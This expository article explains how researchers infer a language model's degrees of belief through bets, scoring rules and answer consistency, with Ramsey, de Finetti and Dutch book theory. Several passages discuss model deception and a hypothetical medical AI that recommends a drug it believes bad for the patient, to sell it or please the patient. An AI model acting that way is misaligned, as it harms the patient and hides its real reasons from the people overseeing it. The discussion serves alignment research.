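# Inferring a language model's degrees of belief from its bets and the consistency of its answers

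## Degrees of belief and why anyone would measure a language model's

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes a proposition, where 0 means certainty that it is false and 1 means certainty that it is true. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti linked credences to betting, and economists and psychologists have since inferred people's credences from their choices. Researchers now try to infer the credences of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by offering them bets, giving them decisions that depend on an uncertain fact, and checking whether their answers to logically related questions are consistent.

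Measuring a model's degrees of belief can help explain why it behaves badly. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat bothering the patient as something to avoid. These faults produce the same behaviour but need different fixes. Some of the behaviour people most worry about is also defined partly by belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that to deceive someone is to mislead them knowingly, so a test for deception needs some account of what the model believed when it wrote the false sentence.

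### Credence, coherence, calibration

A cyclist might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. This number measures how confident she is, which is different from her opinion about the chance of rain. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that someone can be 99% confident that Paris is in France without believing there is a 99% chance that it is.

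Her credences are coherent if they agree with some single probability distribution. None can be negative, and her credences in a set of possibilities must add up to 1 if exactly one of them must come true. Her credence in a broader proposition must equal the sum of her credences in the possibilities it covers. So if she gives rain 0.7, she must give a dry day 0.3, and she cannot give "rain and strong wind" more than 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. These sum to 1.05, so no probability distribution contains both.

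Her credences can be coherent without being accurate. If she lives in a desert and gives rain 0.7 and no rain 0.3 every day, her credences are coherent but useless for deciding what to wear. Calibration is one way to check credences against the facts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the propositions to which she gives 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other number she uses. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single outcome can't show whether she has it. It is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

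The Brier score catches this. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried that forecasters were playing to whatever scoring system their employer used instead of reporting what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring each forecast by its squared distance from what happened. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, with f for the forecast and o for the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not), the score over n forecasts is

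(1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

and lower is better. If the cyclist says 0.7 and it rains, she scores 0.09 for the day; if it stays dry, 0.49. Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's original scale, which counts the errors for "rain" and for "no rain" separately and so comes out at twice the modern figure, or about 0.095 in today's terms. Saying 0.3 on all ten occasions would have scored 0.21.

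The score also removes the incentive to misreport one's credence. Suppose the cyclist's real credence is p and she reports q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 to sound decisive would worsen her expected score by 0.09. This argument assumes that the forecaster cares about the score, which is reasonable for an employee of the Weather Bureau and much less obvious for a language model.

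### Three numbers for one question

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the model generates text. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of processing layers, each of which refines the information about how the tokens relate to one another. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the first token picked might be "David" and the next "Fincher".

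A language model contains many probabilities, and at least three different numbers could be taken for its credence. Suppose someone shows a model a weather report and asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow.

- The **next-token probability** is the weight that the model gives to "Yes" as the next piece of text. Say it is 0.85.
- The **stated probability** is what the model writes when the question is "How likely is rain in Leeds tomorrow?" Say it writes 60%.
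- The **revealed credence** is the one its choices imply, given assumptions about what it values. Say the model can take a bet that gains two points if it rains and loses one if it does not, and it declines.

The refusal fits badly with the stated 60%. At a credence of 0.6, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and an agent that cared only about its average points would refuse it only if its credence were below one third. (The clash between a stated 60% and a rejected bet at 2:1 is Smolin and Wilder's example; the rain and the 0.85 are made up.) But an agent can also decline a bet because it dislikes risk or betting itself. *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions a person who finds wagers so stressful that she refuses good ones on propositions she is very sure of, so her credence can't be inferred from her refusal.

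A more basic problem is that a next-token probability attaches to a piece of text, while a credence attaches to a proposition. Keeling and Street note that a model can affirm the same proposition with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and each of these takes a share of the probability. The shares also depend on temperature, a user-controlled setting that flattens or sharpens the probability distribution. If "Yes" leads "No" by one unit in the raw scores and no other token matters, "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. It would be odd if a user could change what a model believes by changing this setting. Fixing the temperature at the value used in training, usually 1, solves the temperature problem.

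Hofweber and colleagues think the rest can be repaired as well. They would add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to "Is it the case that p?", do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and define the model's credence in p as

assent / (assent + dissent)

If the assenting answers have a total probability of 0.60 and the dissenting ones 0.15, and the remaining 0.25 goes to evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this", the credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. Keeling and Street object that a formula of this kind discards answers like "probably" and "unlikely", which plainly express an attitude to the proposition, and that there is no obvious way to combine a 70% weight on "Yes" with a 12% weight on "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers deliberately. They argue that a hedge is a report on the model's own confidence, and that whether the report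 is accurate should remain a separate question. That seems a fair reply, but it doesn't address the effect of rewording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing but can produce different probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues also concede that their definition fails for a model that has learned to lie.

In practice, the probability a model assigns to an answer depends heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five small open models' answers to questions from four standard datasets and changed only the text before each answer. They scored each answer by the average probability of its tokens. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Some rise is expected,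 since a model should assign its own answer a higher probability after the prompt that produced it. But the ranking of the answers also changed, which a uniform rescaling of the scores could not cause. The chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

A model's stated probabilities can differ widely from its token probabilities on the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability, and 60 to 78 points above the share of answers that were right. One of its models was Gemma 3 4B, a small system that got 16% of the questions right, so these gaps are a poor guide to the best current models. But they show that a model can write "90%" while its output distribution is spread thinly over many answers.

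Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared all three kinds of evidence directly. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, using separate questions to rescale these probabilities to match the models' actual accuracy. In another pass, they showed each model its own answer and had it pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with the option of declining to answer. The token-based and stated measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict which questions a model would decline even when the researchers controlled for the other. The stated measure did so even though it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

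GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a point of indifference between answering and declining at a token-based confidence of about 77%. That figure depends partly on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A choice always depends on both the probability the model assigns to an answer and how heavily it weighs a mistake.

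Experiments have produced conflicting results on how closely a model's choices follow the probabilities it states. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), adding fabricated evidence to unanswerable questions made models commit to an answer 48 percentage points more often, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models report their uncertainty accurately and then act as though errors carried almost no penalty. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models accept and decline contracts in a roughly rational way given the chances of success they report for themselves, and Yamin and colleagues find only small discrepancies for the strongest models they tested. The conflict probably comes partly from differences between the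 models and partly from differences between the tasks. Researchers therefore can't assume in advance that a model acts on the probability it states.

### Good faith and belief-relative alignment

Suppose an AI medical adviser recommends an antibiotic to a patient with a chest infection. The infection turns out to be viral, so the drug does nothing for it, and the patient develops a severe rash. The advice was bad for the patient, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the adviser was acting in the patient's interest.

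Suppose the antibiotic is worth roughly 10 points to the patient if the infection is bacterial and minus 2 if it is viral, and doing nothing is worth 0. Recommending the drug then serves the patient, on average, whenever the probability of a bacterial infection is above one sixth. If the adviser's credence was 0.9, it expected the drug to be worth 8.8 points, and the recommendation was an honest mistake. If its credence was 0.1, it expected the drug to be worth minus 0.8 points, and it recommended something it believed was bad for the patient. Perhaps it gave weight to selling the drug, or to pleasing a patient who had asked for a prescription. The recommendation and the rash are the same in both cases, so whether the adviser made an honest mistake depends on its credence.

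The adviser has belief-relative alignment in the first case and lacks it in the second. A system has this property if it chooses what would be best for its principal, the person or group it is meant to serve, supposing its own credences were right. The idea goes back to 2018, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano had in mind a devoted human assistant, who may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is wrong about the employer's tastes but is still trying to do what the employer wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called the property "intent alignment".

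Christiano defined alignment by what an AI system is trying to do, and he granted that this was imprecise, partly because it is unclear what counts as a motive in such a system. Belief-relative alignment replaces the motive with a comparison between what the system chose and what its credences recommended. Other alignment researchers objected to Christiano's definition on the grounds that a well-meaning system with badly mistaken beliefs could still cause a catastrophe, and that it is hard to distinguish being wrong about what people want from pursuing something else. The first objection applies equally to the belief-relative version. An adviser can meet that standard and still kill the patient, so meeting it does not establish competence or safety. The standard can separate two kinds of failure that call for different responses, much as a hospital would retrain a doctor who misjudged a case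 and dismiss one who took money to prescribe.

Applying the standard requires knowing the adviser's credence, which brings back the measurement problem. Recommending the antibiotic shows that the adviser put the chance of a bacterial infection above one sixth only if the adviser was trying to help, which is what the observer wanted to find out. The adviser's stated probability would solve this problem only if it were the number that guided the recommendation. So the first question is whether a model whose choices fit a single set of credences actually has those credences.

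The second question concerns models whose choices are inconsistent. Suppose the adviser acts as if the chance of a bacterial infection were 0.3 when the case notes describe the options in terms of benefits, but 0.05 when they describe the same options in terms of harms. The antibiotic was the right choice for the patient if the chance was 0.3, but the wrong one if it was 0.05. If the adviser has no single credence, it is unclear what it would mean to judge its recommendation by its own beliefs.

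## How Ramsey and de Finetti read belief from bets

The medical adviser's choice could reveal its credence only to someone who already knew what it valued. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to recover both an agent's beliefs and its values from its choices. The essay came out in 1931, the year after he died. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, had independently arrived at a similar theory by 1928. He simplified the problem by using money to measure value.

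### Ramsey's method

Ramsey first considered asking people how strongly they feel that something is true, but he rejected the idea because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the example that when he cuts a slice of bread to eat, he is nearly certain it will nourish him and not poison him, yet he feels nothing in particular about it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. Bets are convenient actions to study, and Ramsey thought they were more ordinary than they look, since anyone who goes to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

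Ramsey saw a problem with using money bets to measure belief. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so large stakes distort the measurement, and people don't bother to think about very small ones. He therefore built a scale of value from the agent's own choices before measuring any credences.

He started by looking for an ethically neutral proposition, which is one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how good the agent thinks things are. For most people, whether a coin tossed in another town landed heads is such a proposition. Suppose a woman prefers a week's holiday to a day's holiday. An experimenter offers her two gambles, one that gives the week if the coin landed heads and the day if it landed tails, and another that gives the day for heads and the week for tails. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, her credence in heads must be one half. With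 P for her credence in heads, and U₁ and U₂ for the values of the week and the day, her indifference means that

P × U₁ + (1 − P) × U₂ = P × U₂ + (1 − P) × U₁

which rearranges to (2P − 1)(U₁ − U₂) = 0. She prefers the week, so U₁ − U₂ is not zero, and P has to be ½. The experimenter needs to know only that she prefers one holiday to the other, and does not need to know by how much.

The coin then provides a way to measure how much she values outcomes. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", where the letters stand for any four outcomes, then A and D have the same total value as B and C, because each outcome has a weight of one half. The gap in value between A and B therefore equals the gap between C and D, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* show algebraically. Once the experimenter can recognise equal gaps, a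 scale is easy to construct, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 10. An outcome she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between these two is worth 5, one she likes as much as a toss between the 5 and the 10 is worth 7.5, and so on. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

With the scale in place, the experimenter can measure her credence in any proposition p. The experimenter looks for an outcome worth α that she would accept for certain in exchange for a gamble worth β if p is true and γ if it is false. Her indifference means that α = P(p) × β + (1 − P(p)) × γ, so

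P(p) = (α − γ) / (β − γ)

If a person is indifferent between a sure outcome worth 6 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it stays dry, her credence in rain is (6 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 0.6. The utility scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, but they cancel out. Converting the three values as if from Celsius to Fahrenheit gives 42.8, 50 and 32, and (42.8 − 32)/(50 − 32) is also 0.6.

The proposition in this last step doesn't have to be neutral, but the values 10 and 0 must account for everything that happens in each outcome, including the rain. If the woman hates getting wet, a prize she would value at 10 on a dry day is worth less than 10 when she also gets soaked, and the experimenter has to use the lower figure.

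Ramsey's formula assumes that the agent picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by her credences, and that her credences in p and in its negation add up to 1. Ramsey also listed conditions on preferences, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He sketched a proof, of the kind philosophers call a representation theorem, that anyone who meets his conditions chooses as if she had a scale of values and a coherent set of credences. Some philosophers doubt that there are as many ethically neutral propositions as Ramsey needed, and Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a new representation theorem that doesn't use them. Gillies objects on practical grounds to Ramsey's supposition that an experimenter could get someone to rank all possible courses of the world, which Gillies considers fantasy compared with a £1 bet on tomorrow's weather.

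### De Finetti's betting quotient

De Finetti's early method is close to that £1 bet. A psychologist who wants to know a man's credence in rain asks him to name a number q, his betting quotient. The psychologist then chooses a stake S. The man pays q × S and receives S if it rains. If he names 0.6 and the psychologist chooses £10, he pays £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains. The psychologist can also choose a negative stake. If the stake is minus £10, the man collects £6 now and owes £10 if it rains.

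The man has to name his number before he knows which side of the bet he will be on, which gives him a reason to name his actual credence. If his credence is p, he expects to gain (p − q) × S from a bet at quotient q. Whenever q differs from p, the psychologist can choose the sign of S that gives him an expected loss, so he can rule out that loss only by naming q = p. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who must quote a price without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell. De Finetti tried the method on his students, who gave betting quotients for Italian football matches. He also invited the porter to take part, and the porter nearly always did best.

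The protection fails if the man thinks he can predict which stake the psychologist will choose. If he feels sure it will be positive, he does better by naming a number below his credence, because he then pays less for the ticket. Near the end of his life, de Finetti wrote that betting belongs to the theory of games and not to probability. By then he preferred to pay forecasters by scoring rules like the one Brier had proposed, where no opponent picks a side.

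### The Dutch book theorem

A person could name any numbers as betting quotients, but Ramsey and de Finetti both saw that some combinations let an opponent make a set of bets that is certain to win money from him. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

Take a woman whose betting quotient is a for rain and b for no rain, and a bookmaker who chooses the same stake S for both bets. She pays (a + b) × S in total. Exactly one of her two tickets will win, so she gets back S, and her net result whatever the weather is

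S × (1 − a − b)

If a + b is more than 1, the bookmaker chooses a positive stake and the bettor loses. If a + b is less than 1, the bookmaker chooses a negative stake, so she sells both tickets for less than she will have to pay out and loses again. Someone with quotients of 0.75 and 0.30, the incoherent pair from the earlier example, would pay £1.05 for two tickets together worth exactly £1.

If a + b equals 1, and neither number is negative, no choice of stakes can guarantee her a loss. Suppose the bookmaker sets a stake of S on rain and a different stake T on no rain. She nets b × (S − T) if it rains and a × (T − S) if it doesn't. These can't both be losses, because S − T and T − S have opposite signs.

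By the Dutch book theorem, if a person's betting quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss. Quotients break these laws if one is negative, if a certainty gets a quotient other than 1, or if the quotients for mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to the quotient for "one or the other". Suppose a man gives a quotient of 0.3 to tomorrow's first precipitation being rain, 0.2 to its being snow, and 0.4 to its being rain or snow. A bookmaker sells him £1 tickets on rain and on snow for 50 pence together, and buys a £1 ticket on "rain or snow" from him for 40 pence. If either of his tickets pays out, he owes the same amount on the one he sold, so he loses 10 pence whatever happens. De Finetti extended the argument to conditional credences by using bets that are called off if the condition fails.

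John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the quotients obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. Gillies proves this for a set of events of which exactly one must occur by averaging the bookmaker's gains across the possible cases, using the agent's own quotients as weights. The average is zero, whatever stakes the bookmaker chose. If every gain were positive, the average would be positive too, so in at least one case the bookmaker makes no profit.

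Without the converse, the Dutch book theorem would give no one a reason to be coherent, because coherent people might be just as vulnerable to a Dutch book. Together, the two theorems justify using "coherent" both for credences that fit a probability distribution and for credences that are safe from a Dutch book. They also let us measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is by the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against it, called the arbitrage profit.

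Both results depend on what counts as a certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, by the philosopher Susan Vineberg, gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over". Anyone who bets against this is sure to lose, but it is not a truth of logic. If the laws of probability require certainty only about logical truths, such a person would still count as coherent.

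### Savage's comparison

The American statistician L. J. Savage used an easier kind of choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The agent picks which of two events a fixed prize will depend on, instead of naming a price. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the simplest version, in which someone chooses between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. If she picks P, she thinks P is more likely.

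This choice reveals the order of her credences without any knowledge of how much she values a dollar. If winning is worth W to her and not winning is worth L, then picking P over Q improves her prospects by

(credence in P − credence in Q) × (W − L)

on average. As long as she would rather win than not, the sign depends only on her credences. To get a number, the experimenter compares the event with draws from an urn. Suppose the woman would rather have £100 depend on rain than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 59 red balls out of 100, but would rather have it depend on the urn once it holds 61. Her credence in rain then lies between 0.59 and 0.61, assuming she thinks each ball is equally likely to come out.

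Savage's method requires a prize that is worth the same to the bettor whichever event occurs. A ticket to an open-air concert doesn't meet this condition if the bet is on the weather. Someone who thinks rain is more likely might still pick "the concert if it's dry" over "the concert if it rains", because she doesn't want to sit through a concert in the rain.

### When prices and credences come apart

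For people who don't value money in proportion to its amount, a price can be a long way from a credence. Take a woman who has £100 and whose credence in rain is exactly 0.5. The value of money to her grows with its logarithm, so that doubling her wealth would help her as much as halving it would hurt. If she pays x for a ticket that returns £100 if it rains, she will end up with either 200 − x or 100 − x. The highest price she will pay is the one that leaves her no better and no worse off on average than keeping her £100:

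½ log(200 − x) + ½ log(100 − x) = log 100

This simplifies to (200 − x)(100 − x) = 10,000, and x is about 38.2. An observer who took her price for her credence would put her credence in rain at 0.38. She would also pay about £38 for a ticket on no rain, so the observer would conclude that her two credences add up to 0.76 and are therefore incoherent.

A bookmaker who tried to exploit this would fail. The Dutch book against quotients that sum to less than 1 requires her to sell both tickets, and by the same calculation she won't sell either for less than about £61.80. She wouldn't both buy and sell at any single price, so she has no betting quotient for a £100 ticket in de Finetti's sense, even though she has a definite credence.

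Reducing the stakes nearly removes the problem. For a ticket that returns £1, she would pay almost 49.9 pence. De Finetti restricted his bets to small sums for this reason, and Gillies thinks an experimenter can usually find a stake too small to hurt the subject but large enough to make him think. Ramsey's formula gives the right answer even at the large stake. In natural logarithms, her sure £100 is worth 4.605, and buying the ticket at £38.20 leaves her with 5.086 if she wins and 4.124 if she loses, so the formula gives (4.605 − 4.124)/(5.086 − 4.124) = 0.5. Savage's comparison works too, because she would be indifferent between a £100 ticket on rain and the same ticket on a fair coin.

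Dislike of betting is a separate problem. Suppose the woman dislikes buying bets enough that she would pay 10 pence to avoid buying one. She will then pay only about 40 pence for a £1 ticket that she otherwise values at 50 pence. The distortion is proportionally larger for smaller stakes, because the 10 pence stays the same. In Savage's method, both options are gambles, so an equal dislike of each cancels out. The method doesn't help with someone who refuses to choose, or who dislikes betting on one subject more than another, as many people would with the death of a friend.

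Making a bet can affect whether the proposition bet on is true. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it, and that her betting rates reflect the second. Suppose a man is 95% sure that he will make no bets today. He shouldn't pay anything to bet on that proposition, because making the bet would make it false. Lowering the stakes or using a better scale of value doesn't solve the problem. Ramsey recognized the general problem and compared it to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field.

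An experimenter can work around many of these problems, but they are more serious for anyone who defines a credence as a disposition to bet. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue against such definitions in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely things are but is indifferent to what happens. He therefore has no inclination to take one bet over another, yet he seems to have credences. A defender of the definition could appeal to the bets the monk would make if he wanted money, but a monk who wanted money would be a rather different person and might also have different beliefs.

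The philosopher David Christensen similarly points out that credences affect more than betting. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of someone who is highly confident that his partner loves him. He would probably pay a high price for a bet on it, but he would also feel joy, plan to spend time with his partner, and expect them to be together in five years. Any one of these effects could be absent while the others remain, and there's no obvious reason to think that its effect on betting is what makes his state a credence. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic notion that nobody can define in terms of preferences. Ramsey's and de Finetti's methods could still be good ways to measure it.

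### What a sure loss proves

The Dutch book argument for coherence is weak if its point is that incoherent people will lose money. Someone with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bookmaker, and if she does, she can decline to bet. She might also profit. The bookmaker who sold her two tickets for £1.05 could have bought them from her at the same prices, and she would then have gained 5 pence whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". It seems to support a parallel argument that people ought to break the laws of probability to be open to sure gains.

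Hájek answers the Czech book by supposing that people accept bets that look better than fair to them, as well as bets that look exactly fair. Coherent people can then make sure gains too. A woman who gives rain and no rain a credence of 0.5 each would pay 40 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 40 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, so she would gain 20 pence either way. Sure gains are therefore not special to incoherent people, but only incoherent people risk sure losses at their own odds. This answer doesn't show that a person who never bets has any reason to worry about incoherence.

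Some philosophers have tried to close that gap by imagining people who must post a price for everything and let an opponent choose the side. Posting coherent prices is prudent in that situation, but prudent prices can differ from reasonable credences. Suppose a man has to post a price on whether some 50-digit number is prime, and he has no idea. If he posts 0.5, an opponent who has done the arithmetic will certainly take half the stake from him. If he posts 1, he may lose the whole stake or nothing. Vineberg points out that an intermediate credence can still reflect his evidence better.

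The arguments also rely on the package principle, which holds that someone who would accept each of several bets on its own would accept them all together. Vineberg describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets that could win him enough for a newspaper, but he would refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. The woman with quotients of 0.75 and 0.30 has an even better reason to refuse. Once she holds the rain ticket, she can work out that adding the other one would guarantee a loss, and decline it. Stating the payoffs in units of value instead of money solves the bus fare problem only if value adds up across bets, which assumes an answer to how bets combine that the principle was supposed to establish. Small stakes make the assumption more plausible, since a few pence rarely change what the next bet is worth, but she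 still has no obligation to accept two bets that she can see will lose together.

Another response is that the bets display a fault that was already in the beliefs. Ramsey probably meant something like this. He wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The man with the precipitation bets fits this description, because he values protection against rain or snow at 50 pence when it comes as two tickets and at 40 pence when it comes as one. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this a divided mind. The medical adviser whose apparent credence moved from 0.3 to 0.05 with the wording of the notes has a similar fault.

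A person can be incoherent without giving two different values to the same thing. Vineberg's example is someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because he hasn't heard that anyone has proved it. If coherence requires certainty about mathematical truths, he is incoherent, even though he may have a single, steady opinion about the theorem.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, wants to remove the practical side of the Dutch book argument. It is irrational to believe P and disbelieve "P or Q", and he suggests that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is irrational in much the same way. In his version of the argument, a credence sanctions certain odds as fair, whether or not the person ever bets. Incoherent credences sanction a set of bets as fair that cannot all be fair, because together they lose in every case.

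The package principle is also a problem for this version, since beliefs that sanction two bets separately may not sanction the pair. Christensen later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every pound equally. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent and must therefore be defective in everyone. Vineberg objects that a simple agent's bets come from both her beliefs and her unusual preferences, so the sure loss doesn't show which is at fault. That objection seems right. Christensen's comparison with ordinary belief is persuasive on its own, and the bets may not add much to it.

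In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani tries to draw a closer analogy between incoherence and logical inconsistency. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if they can't all be true under any interpretation of their non-logical words. She counts an agent as incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every such interpretation of the claims. The book against 0.75 and 0.30 meets this condition, since it would work just as well if "rain" meant "snow" or "Tuesday". This explains why the loss doesn't depend on the bookmaker knowing more about the weather. Mahtani still assumes, however, that the agent would accept the bets.

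Vineberg defends the more limited conclusion that if an agent's credences guide how she values options in the standard way, a Dutch book shows that her beliefs and values together produce self-defeating evaluations. Even this conclusion depends heavily on what "the standard way" means. Brian Hedden points out that the usual link between credences and fair odds already assumes that an agent's credence in "not H" is 1 minus her credence in H, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove.

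The assumption matters for the woman with credences of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain. The usual calculation weights her possible loss on a rain ticket by 1 − 0.75, or 0.25, and so makes 75 pence a fair price for a £1 ticket. If she instead weights the loss by her actual credence in no rain, 0.30, a price of x is fair when 0.75 × (1 − x) = 0.30 × x, which gives about 71.4 pence. The same reasoning gives about 28.6 pence for the ticket on no rain. The two prices add up to exactly £1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her with these tickets, even though her credences add up to 1.05.

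## What a language model's bets can show

Ramsey's and de Finetti's methods work only if the agent wants the prize, and a language model may not want anything an experimenter can offer. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive a payment and might not care about money even if it had a bank account. Scoring rules such as Brier's have the same problem, because they encourage honest reports only from someone who wants the reward. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look for a model's beliefs in its internal workings instead.

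Most experimenters tell the model what each outcome is worth. A prompt might say that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and the goal is to finish with as many points as possible. The method requires the model to choose as if only the points mattered, whether or not they matter to it otherwise. Similarly, a Monopoly player has no use for the paper money outside the game, but as long as she is trying to win, the price she offers for a street shows how much rent she expects from it.

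Another response is to assume nothing about what the model values. Yamin and colleagues did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using a test that allows any utility function. The test checks whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its choices. Like any test that makes no assumptions about the model's values, it can't recover a probability from the choices alone.

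### Why choices can't separate beliefs from values

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, have to decide whether to treat a patient for an infection. Each will treat if the expected cost of missing an infection is greater than the expected cost of treating someone who doesn't have one. With p for the doctor's credence that the patient is infected, the condition is

p × (cost of a missed case) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless treatment)

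Anna's credence is 0.2, and she thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment. Ben's credence is 0.5, and he thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. Anna compares 0.2 × 4 with 0.8 × 1, and Ben compares 0.5 × 1 with 0.5 × 1. Both are indifferent between treating and not treating, so an observer can't tell from their choices that their credences differ.

Giving both doctors more evidence doesn't reveal the difference between their credences. Suppose a test comes back positive, which both doctors know is twice as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones. Anna's credence rises to 1/3 and Ben's to 2/3. Anna now compares 4/3 with 2/3, Ben compares 2/3 with 1/3, and both treat the patient. If they had instead seen a result half as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones, their credences would have fallen to 1/9 and 1/3, and neither would have treated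 the patient.

Bayes' rule explains why they always agree. A doctor's odds after seeing some evidence are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient is infected than if not. The condition for treating therefore becomes

prior odds × likelihood ratio × cost ratio > 1

where the cost ratio is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a needless treatment. Anna has prior odds of 1/4 and a cost ratio of 4, while Ben has 1 for both. The prior odds and the cost ratio enter only as a product, which is 1 for each doctor, so Anna and Ben will make the same choice whatever the evidence. An observer could watch them treat a million such patients and learn that the product is 1, but never how much of it is belief and how much is value. Changing the costs by a known factor doesn't help either. If missed cases became twice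 as costly, the product would be 2 for both.

The problem also arises in choices among more than two options. If an agent halves the odds it gives to some possibility but cares twice as much about everything at stake if that possibility is true, all of its choices stay the same.

An observer needs an extra assumption to tell the doctors apart. If the observer knew that Ben minded both mistakes equally, they could infer from his being undecided at first that his credence was 0.5. They could also work out how bad Anna considers one mistake relative to the other if they trusted the probability she stated. Savage's comparison would also distinguish the doctors. Suppose each can choose to win £10 if the patient is infected, or £10 if a ball drawn from an urn with 35 red balls out of 100 is red. Anna will choose the urn and Ben the infection. This method relies on £10 being worth the same to them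 whether or not the patient is infected, which an observer could not establish from their treatment decisions.

In experiments on models, the points in the prompt take the place of the £10. But a model may have other tendencies that affect its choices. If its training has made it reluctant to raise false alarms, it may avoid betting on an infection even when that bet offers the most points. The observer would then underestimate the model's credence that there is an infection.

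Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested how fully models adopt a utility function they are given. In four medical diagnosis problems, they asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, for the probability that each patient had the condition. In separate prompts, the models had to diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. The researchers treated the stated probabilities as the models' beliefs and worked out which utilities best explained the decisions. They then told the models to use particular utilities and repeated the calculation. The inferred utilities usually moved towards the instructed ones, but they often stopped short or overshot, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way.

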